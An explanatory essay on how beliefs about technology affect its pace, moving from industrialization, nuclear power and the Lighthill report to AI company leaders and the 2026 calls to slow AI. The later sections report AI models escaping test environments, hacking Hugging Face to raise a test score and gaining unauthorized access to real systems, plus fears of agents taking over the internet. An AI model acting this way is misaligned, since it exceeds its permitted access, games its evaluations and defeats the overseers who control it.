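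This is good evidence that science and technology began to help each other before growth took off. However, Koschnick did not measure belief in progress, and a mechanic can learn from a physicist without having any view about the future of humanity. The exchange of knowledge could have produced both the growth and the optimism. Belief and growth most likely reinforced each other, but nobody has estimated how much later Britain would have industrialized if its writers had been less optimistic.

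### Religiosity and patents

Economists have also looked for beliefs that hold innovation back. Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni found that more religious countries and American states have fewer patents per person. In a follow-up, *Religion and Innovation* (2015), they used five waves of the World Values Survey to relate five measures of individuals' religiosity to 11 attitudes, such as views of science, willingness to take risks and whether people value imagination in children. In nearly all of 52 regressions, more religious people were less favorable to innovation, even after the researchers controlled for social background, country and year.

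The survey makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from differences between rich and poor countries, but it cannot show that religion reduces innovation. A person's upbringing could affect both their faith and their taste for risk, and people who favor new ideas may drift away from religion. Science can also affect religion. In Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni's own model, in *Forbidden Fruits*, some discoveries erode religious beliefs.

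Religious belief also varies too much to treat as the opposite of belief in progress. Robert Merton, who described the self-fulfilling prophecy, argued in 1938 that Puritanism encouraged science in seventeenth-century England because Puritans thought that studying nature honored God. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since countries differ in what they let people patent and in how often inventors apply.

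### False alarms about rivals

False beliefs make it easier to separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the facts. Twice in the twentieth century, Americans greatly overestimated a rival's weapons program, and in the 1980s Americans and the British overestimated a Japanese computer project.

| Alarm | What people believed | What was true | What they spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Germany might build a bomb first | Germany did research, but decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale | About $2 billion on the Manhattan Project |
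| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than America | In 1961 it had only a handful, and America had more | Part of the cost of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japan would lead the world with computers that could reason | Japan spent about $400 million and missed its main goals | About $1 billion on Strategic Computing in America and £350 million on the Alvey program in Britain |

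Fear of a German atomic bomb is the best evidence that a mistaken belief can speed up a technology. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists on the American project were refugees from Hitler who joined because they feared what he would do with such a weapon.

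The fear was reasonable in 1939 and became false only later, but it was not enough by itself. The American government spent very little on the idea until 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready during the war. The project began in earnest once officials held both the correct belief that a bomb was feasible and the doubtful one about Germany. Without the fear of Germany, the government would probably have found it harder to justify spending so much on an untested weapon during a war.

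A project started because of a false belief can continue after people learn the truth. In November 1944 an American mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when that reason was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. By then, they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, the need to justify a large investment and, for some leaders, a future rivalry with the Soviet Union.

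The missile gap is weaker evidence. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but in February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles and submarines.

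The belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause, since the spending rose after McNamara had begun to doubt the gap. Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defense, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. The alarm also increased the number of missiles more than it advanced the technology, because President Eisenhower had made the first American intercontinental missile a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The more lasting American response to Sputnik may have been the research agency ARPA, later called DARPA. Eisenhower's government set it up in 1958, and it became the main funder of early American AI. But Sputnik was a real Soviet achievement, so ARPA's founding does not count as the effect of a false belief.

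Japan's Fifth Generation project brought the same kind of alarm to AI. The Japanese government planned to spend ten years developing computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that America could lose its lead in computing. That year DARPA began Strategic Computing, whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle and a computerized assistant for fighter pilots. Britain started the Alvey program after its delegates heard Japan's plans at a conference in Tokyo.

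America alone spent more than twice as much on its response as Japan spent on the project. Japanese engineers built working parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers needed the special machines. Alvey and Strategic Computing also paid for chips and software, so not all of the money went to AI. DARPA's managers had their own reasons to want a large computing program, so some of the money might have come even without the Japanese project.

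The effect on AI's capabilities is harder to judge than the effect on spending. Strategic Computing supported useful work on speech recognition and parallel computing, but DARPA did not get the general machine intelligence it had hoped for. It cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, when the market for specialized AI computers also collapsed. The alarm probably made some research happen sooner, but it also put money into methods that were not ready. The disappointment made AI harder to fund for years.

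### Fear and nuclear power

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have built reactors.

After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was 0.7 per country, or about ten reactors a year in total. In the other 19, there was no drop in the simplest comparison, but there was a drop of about 0.3 after the researchers adjusted for national income or for each country's long-term trend.

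Makarin and colleagues think that coal, oil and gas interests used the public's fear after the Chernobyl accident against nuclear power, their competitor. In votes on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014, members of the US Congress were somewhat less likely before the accident to vote against nuclear power at times when they received more money from fossil fuel companies. After the accident, they were more likely to vote against it at such times, especially when the vote was close. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more articles against nuclear power, and British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against it more often.

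Companies may have donated more to politicians who were already changing their minds. The comparison of countries is a simple before-and-after one, so any other change around 1986 could look like an effect of Chernobyl. Reactors also take many years to build, so most of those that opened in the late 1980s depended on decisions made in the 1970s. According to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, the average American plant took about seven years to build in 1970 and 12 by around 1980.

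American reactor orders had collapsed long before Chernobyl, and even before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* points out. *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, a book explaining the industry's decline, came out in 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

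So Chernobyl cannot have caused the fall in American orders. The number of operating reactors kept rising until about 1990, as utilities finished the plants they had started, and would then have leveled off even without the accident. But Chernobyl could still delay or stop unfinished plants. In an earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

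The usual rival explanation is cost. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and inflation and stricter regulation more than doubled the price of a reactor. But cost and fear are not fully separate, because frightened voters can push for rules and lawsuits that make a plant more expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If the cause were higher wages or slower builders, coal plants should have cost more in those states too. Many environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power, so the difference suggests that local opposition raised costs, although the evidence is only a correlation.

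Some of the extra cost may have paid for real safety. The opposition had a truth-independent effect only if it would have raised costs whether or not the plants were dangerous, and the comparison of states cannot show that.

Decisions to close working reactors are better evidence, because the owners had already paid to build them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy shut its last reactors within a few years. Germany closed about half of its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which followed an earthquake and a tsunami. German reactors were at no greater risk from a tsunami than before. A study that Makarin and colleagues cite found that Germany burned more fossil fuel as a result of the closures, at a social cost of three to eight billion euros a year, mostly from air pollution.

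Fear can therefore stop people from using a technology that works. But the number of reactors, like the number of ChatGPT users, measures how much a technology is used, not how fast it improves. Less use may also slow improvement, because builders who complete few reactors have fewer chances to learn from experience. Still, public fear in democracies did not stop nuclear engineering everywhere. China has recently built reactors in four to six years, at about $2 billion each.

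### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic research, asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to assess the field. His report, which the council published in 1973, divided AI into three parts: automation for practical tasks, computer models of the brain, and work that was supposed to connect the two, above all building general-purpose robots. He approved of the first two parts but thought little of the third.

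Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of a problem. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100 sequences to search after two steps and ten billion after ten. Researchers had shown that their methods worked on small puzzles, but Lighthill doubted that they would work in the real world.

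The council cut its support, and for most of the next decade only a few British universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, did much AI research. Historians often call this the start of the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations.

Lighthill's report may have caused less of the decline in British AI funding than is usually thought. His criticism was largely correct about the programs of the time, and funders might have noticed the lack of results without him. There had also been bitter disputes at Edinburgh, the main British center for AI, over who should control the research and its money. American funding tightened at about the same time. A 1969 law had restricted the Defense Department to research with a clear military purpose, and DARPA was unhappy with its speech-understanding projects. Since American funders had other reasons to cut back, the report cannot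 be the whole explanation for the decline in Britain.

The comparison is imperfect because American officials could read the report too. But the British cuts seem to have gone further, and a council that had received a favorable report would have found it awkward to make them. A reasonable guess is that Lighthill deepened an existing loss of confidence and made it more official.

Britain had cut AI funding partly because of an accurate criticism, and ten years later the Alvey program restored much of it. British researchers had made some progress by then, particularly with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. But exaggerated fear of Japan was part of the reason for the new funding, and it explains the timing better than the researchers' progress does.

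The cuts probably slowed British AI much more than AI as a whole, because researchers could move to countries that were willing to fund their work. Geoffrey Hinton, who finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble getting funding in Britain and moved to the United States. There he helped develop the neural networks that current AI systems depend on.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

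All these technologies attracted enough money to leave a history. Ideas that nobody believed in mostly did not, and their absence distorts the evidence.

Suppose inventors propose 100 machines, and investors fund 40 of them. A historian who studies the machines that exist will find that every one had enthusiastic backers. But those records can't show whether the investors' doubts prevented 60 working machines or saved a lot of money on machines that would have failed. Failed projects are also easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes enthusiasm seem more reliable than it is.

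The research group AI Impacts has tried to fill part of this gap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The project also includes people who merely hesitated, according to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*. The group has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

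- **Geoengineering**, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight. The group puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary experiments.
- **Nuclear power**, in some countries. The estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
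- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. For Covid-19 the estimate is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The group blames the incentives of ethics boards, which get into trouble for harming a volunteer but not for delaying a vaccine.

These estimates span a factor of ten and assume that the technology would have worked. That assumption is most doubtful for geoengineering, because opponents prevented the experiments that would show whether it is safe and whether their objections were right.

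The cases count against Vernor Vinge's claim that competition makes restraint almost impossible, because in each one many people passed up a large reward. But a country without nuclear power can burn gas, and a drug company that runs a slower trial is usually competing with others that follow the same rules. None of those who held back expected to lose a war by waiting. AI Impacts also looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its collection shows that restraint happens but not how often.

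Its longer list of possible cases includes airships, human genetic engineering, the use of nuclear explosions in construction, the slow start of atomic bomb research in the Second World War, and the AI winters. The group has not investigated any of these, and some may have simpler explanations. Airships, for example, lost their appeal partly because airplanes became faster and safer.

Neural networks are a rare case of a neglected technology that later succeeded, so we can see what people had given up. Funding for them dwindled after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not solve certain basic problems. Many researchers took this to mean that the whole approach was hopeless, which the proof did not show. Hinton and a few others kept working on it, and in 2012 a network he built with two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

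Even in this case, it is uncertain how much disbelief slowed progress. The 2012 network learned from more than a million labeled images, using graphics processors far faster than any computer of the 1970s. More faith in neural networks would not have given researchers either in 1975, but it might have led them to better training methods sooner, so that they were ready when the hardware arrived. If Hinton and the others had also given up, historians might now cite neural networks as an idea that failed on its merits.

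## What AI company leaders believed and what their companies did

After Hinton and his students won the image-recognition contest in 2012, four companies bid for the small company they had formed. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu were large businesses. The fourth bidder was DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up, one of whose founders thought AI might wipe out humanity. Google won with a bid of $44 million. People with the same worry later started OpenAI and Anthropic, which, like DeepMind, became leading AI developers.

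### Companies founded by worried people

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Hassabis reached one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

That purchase alarmed Elon Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind. Musk later helped found OpenAI, and in 2024 he sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI opened that December with pledges of $1 billion.

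Two months later, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and urged them to offer higher pay to attract the best researchers. This is unusually direct evidence that fear changed spending. At the end of 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" to matter beside Google. Donors were not going to give that much. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

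Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and soon realized that it would also bring serious risks. He decided that the size of those risks depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could reduce them. He expected rivals to copy the safety methods it published. He also expected job candidates who chose Anthropic for its safety practices to tell the companies they had turned down, which would make those companies more interested in the practices.

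Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

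### Whether their fear made AI faster

In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. This is consistent with the emails and with what is known about DeepMind's early investors, though Altman may have meant it partly as a taunt, since Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop.

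Donors and investors worried about AI also funded Anthropic's first years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given money to work on extinction risks, led its first investment round, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second. The two rounds raised about $700 million.

Some safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, published a way to train a system on people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. They wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT.

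The opposing view is that computing power and commerce would have produced the same race anyway. Graphics processors developed for video games made neural networks practical by 2012. Google, Microsoft and Baidu wanted to buy Hinton's company for ordinary business reasons. Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017. Google also demonstrated a fluent chatbot in 2021 but did not release it to the public. Even Microsoft's support for OpenAI was commercial. In a 2019 email that emerged in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far ahead Google was.

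Google had already built a chatbot, which suggests that OpenAI did not bring the technology forward by many years. But Google had a profitable search business to protect and might have kept its chatbot private for longer. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google reorganized its AI research, and Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The founders' fear probably made the AI boom start earlier, but the boom would have happened without it. Nobody knows how much earlier it started, because someone else might have taken six months or three years to release a similar product.

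Anthropic's restraint made little difference to the pace of AI development. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Fear is also hard to separate from ambition. Anyone who fears AGI must think it is possible, a belief that was rare among investors in 2010 and may have mattered more than the fear. Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In his private journal from 2017, another exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, Greg Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. An entrepreneur who was equally confident that AGI was possible, but not afraid of it, might have founded a similar company.

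### The belief in a race with China

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Talk alone can make countries feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating and lead developers to neglect safety. It can also start an actual race, much as fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project.

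American politicians often use the race with China as an argument against delay. In May 2026 the White House prepared an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump backed off after Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had advised him on AI, pushed against the order at the last minute. Trump said that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

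The belief may have removed an obstacle to faster AI, but the obstacle was small. The testing was voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored it. Trump may also have cited the belief as a respectable reason for a decision he made under pressure from businessmen. The belief did not prevent all restrictions, either. Within two months, the government had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

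The belief that the United States and China are in an AI race could speed up AI development in the United States and slow it in China. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China, which is meant to hold back Chinese developers, and Anthropic wants to keep those limits.

Amodei cites China as a reason not to stop AI development, but not as a reason to rule out slowing it. He writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. But he also argues, as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that if countries agreed on a speed limit, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Altman has likewise said that competitive pressure on America does not justify recklessness.

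Unlike the missile gap, the competition with China is at least partly real, because Chinese companies build capable models. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of believing in a race. American companies would have to compete with Chinese ones, and with each other, even if no politician mentioned a race.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if companies did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research continued. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio,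 a pioneer of neural networks.

No leading company announced a pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced it in July. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was part of what the signers wanted, but OpenAI had just finished GPT-4, so it may not have been planning to train a successor so soon anyway.

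Fortune (2023) collected several warnings about AI from company leaders that spring, including Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI.

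This argument is reasonable for research but applies less well to rules. Laws and inspection systems take years to set up, and governments did not need dangerous models to begin. Amodei was still asking for both in 2026.

AI progress later sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, a year after the letter. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

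The letter did not lead to the pause its signers wanted. It may have had more effect on politics, since governments held their first AI safety summit that November, but ChatGPT's popularity could have brought about the summit without the letter.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Company leaders began asking for ways to slow AI down well before autumn 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to raise its score on an internal test. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer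 systems.

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI behave as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying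 AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Some skeptics think companies encourage talk of doom because it makes their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. In *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Kanchwala reports that he also left two months before his stock options would have vested. Money therefore doesn't explain his resignation well. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

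Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

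1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

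Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each one safe.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" the same day. Altman then agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis had already proposed in July that a federally supervised body test models before release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

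### The charge of self-interest

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. For example, a large company can benefit from safety tests that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

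In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern for safety, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company could abandon any that became inconvenient.

Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would be independent. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. An evaluator at Anthropic would do the same work as the people at nearby desks, perhaps for a fifth of their pay, and would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares such evaluators to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain its client Enron before that company collapsed.

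These objections concern who should control a slowdown. They do not show that slowing down would be a mistake, and Karpf considers a race among unregulated companies the worst option. The complaint that Anthropic gains from its own proposals would be weaker if the company gave something up, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have since done to some extent. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describe the changes that Amodei announced on November 30.

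| When (2026) | Company | What it did | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Said it would slow development of its Astra model | Cybersecurity concerns | Berkowitz |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | An internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet | Lotz |
| September | OpenAI | Decided not to go public that year | To continue its safety work | ABC News |
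| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | A "higher standard of safety", with no particular incident | Ortutay |
| November | Anthropic | Began moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models | To improve safety | Rojas |
| November | Anthropic | Adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones | A first step toward a speed limit on self-improvement | Lotz |

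Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock offering and announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. Karpf is therefore right that Anthropic did not postpone its offering first, whereas OpenAI did postpone its own.

A six-week delay slows progress modestly. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making no progress for six weeks would lower its average for the year to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The actual loss is probably smaller because its researchers can do other work during the delay.

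The 14-day rule could matter more if AI development speeds up further. Suppose each new model is needed to build the next, and a company completes one every T weeks. A two-week wait reduces the company's speed to T/(T + 2) of its original speed, a loss of about 7% if T is 26 weeks and a third if T is four weeks. In practice, a company can keep using its older models while it waits, so these figures are upper limits.

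### Why the leaders agreed

Musk and Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's essay. Most of those who agreed with it had taken similar positions before, so the speed of the endorsements is not strong evidence of an informational cascade, in which each person simply follows the last. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Altman had spoken in July of the "need" to slow AI, and OpenAI had slowed work on Astra in August. Days before the essay, OpenAI had published its own policy, which supported slowing or stopping development when necessary.

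Their agreement may still have depended on one another in a different way. By late July, industry leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could afford to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A small example shows why the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma matters. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race:

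- If both slow down, each gains 3.
- If both race, each gains 1.
- If only one races, the one that slowed down gains 0, and the other gains either 4 or 2.

If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Only an enforceable rule can change the result, not promises. If racing alone is worth 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own AI, each company should slow down when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Public agreement can then change the result, and so can inspectors who check that the other company has kept its word.

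Greater fear of AI could therefore turn the first situation into the second by making victory seem less valuable. The leaders' behavior is mixed. Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for a law or a promise from every rival, which does not fit a strict prisoner's dilemma. But the delay was short, and most of Amodei's plan still depends on governments.

Shared evidence best explains the timing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had seen their models break into real systems that summer, whereas Amodei says the models of 2023 could not carry out significant cyberattacks. Coxon's resignation added pressure and attention but little new evidence about the technology, since people inside the companies had been giving similar warnings for months. Berkowitz describes "public and congressional outrage" that week but does not think the essay was necessarily a direct response to it.

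Self-interest explains the proposed remedies better than it explains the agreement. In July and August, company leaders published rival plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, argued for open models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei, whose company sells access to models it keeps private, wanted mandatory tests and tighter controls on chips. Each may have sincerely preferred the plan that also helped his business. The same public evidence did not convince everyone. Zuckerberg dissented, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

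If a rule that Anthropic supports began to cost the company more than it cost rivals, and Anthropic then tried to weaken the rule, that would be strong evidence for Karpf's view.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic was speeding up its AI development while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, who examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

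The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures, in which 1 means no change from the earlier rate:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
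| The same scores, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, which would make the recent improvement look larger, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimates also cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and Anthropic might be improving more slowly at messier work.

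Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and if true, withholding it would help slow AI development, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

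Some of Karpf's worries about evaluators apply to METR's review of Anthropic. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and published criticism of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

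METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this estimate. If it is right, AI's effect on its own development may now be larger than any effect of a recent change in belief. But people still decide how much to use AI in research, and the 14-day rule is an attempt to limit that use.

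METR's finding cannot show that Amodei's words had no effect, because less than seven weeks of the year of progress it measured came after the September essay. If Anthropic had worked at twice its old rate until September 12 and returned to the old rate the next day, its average for the year would still have been about 1.9 times the old rate, well within METR's range of uncertainty. The models METR examined in October also resulted from decisions made months earlier, and Anthropic did not announce its training delay until after METR had finished.

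### What data from 2027 could show

To measure the effect of the slowdown, researchers would need to assess Anthropic again in 2027, including its unreleased models. Comparing the results with those from 2026 would not be enough, because if AI keeps getting better at AI research, Anthropic could slow itself down considerably and still develop AI faster than before.

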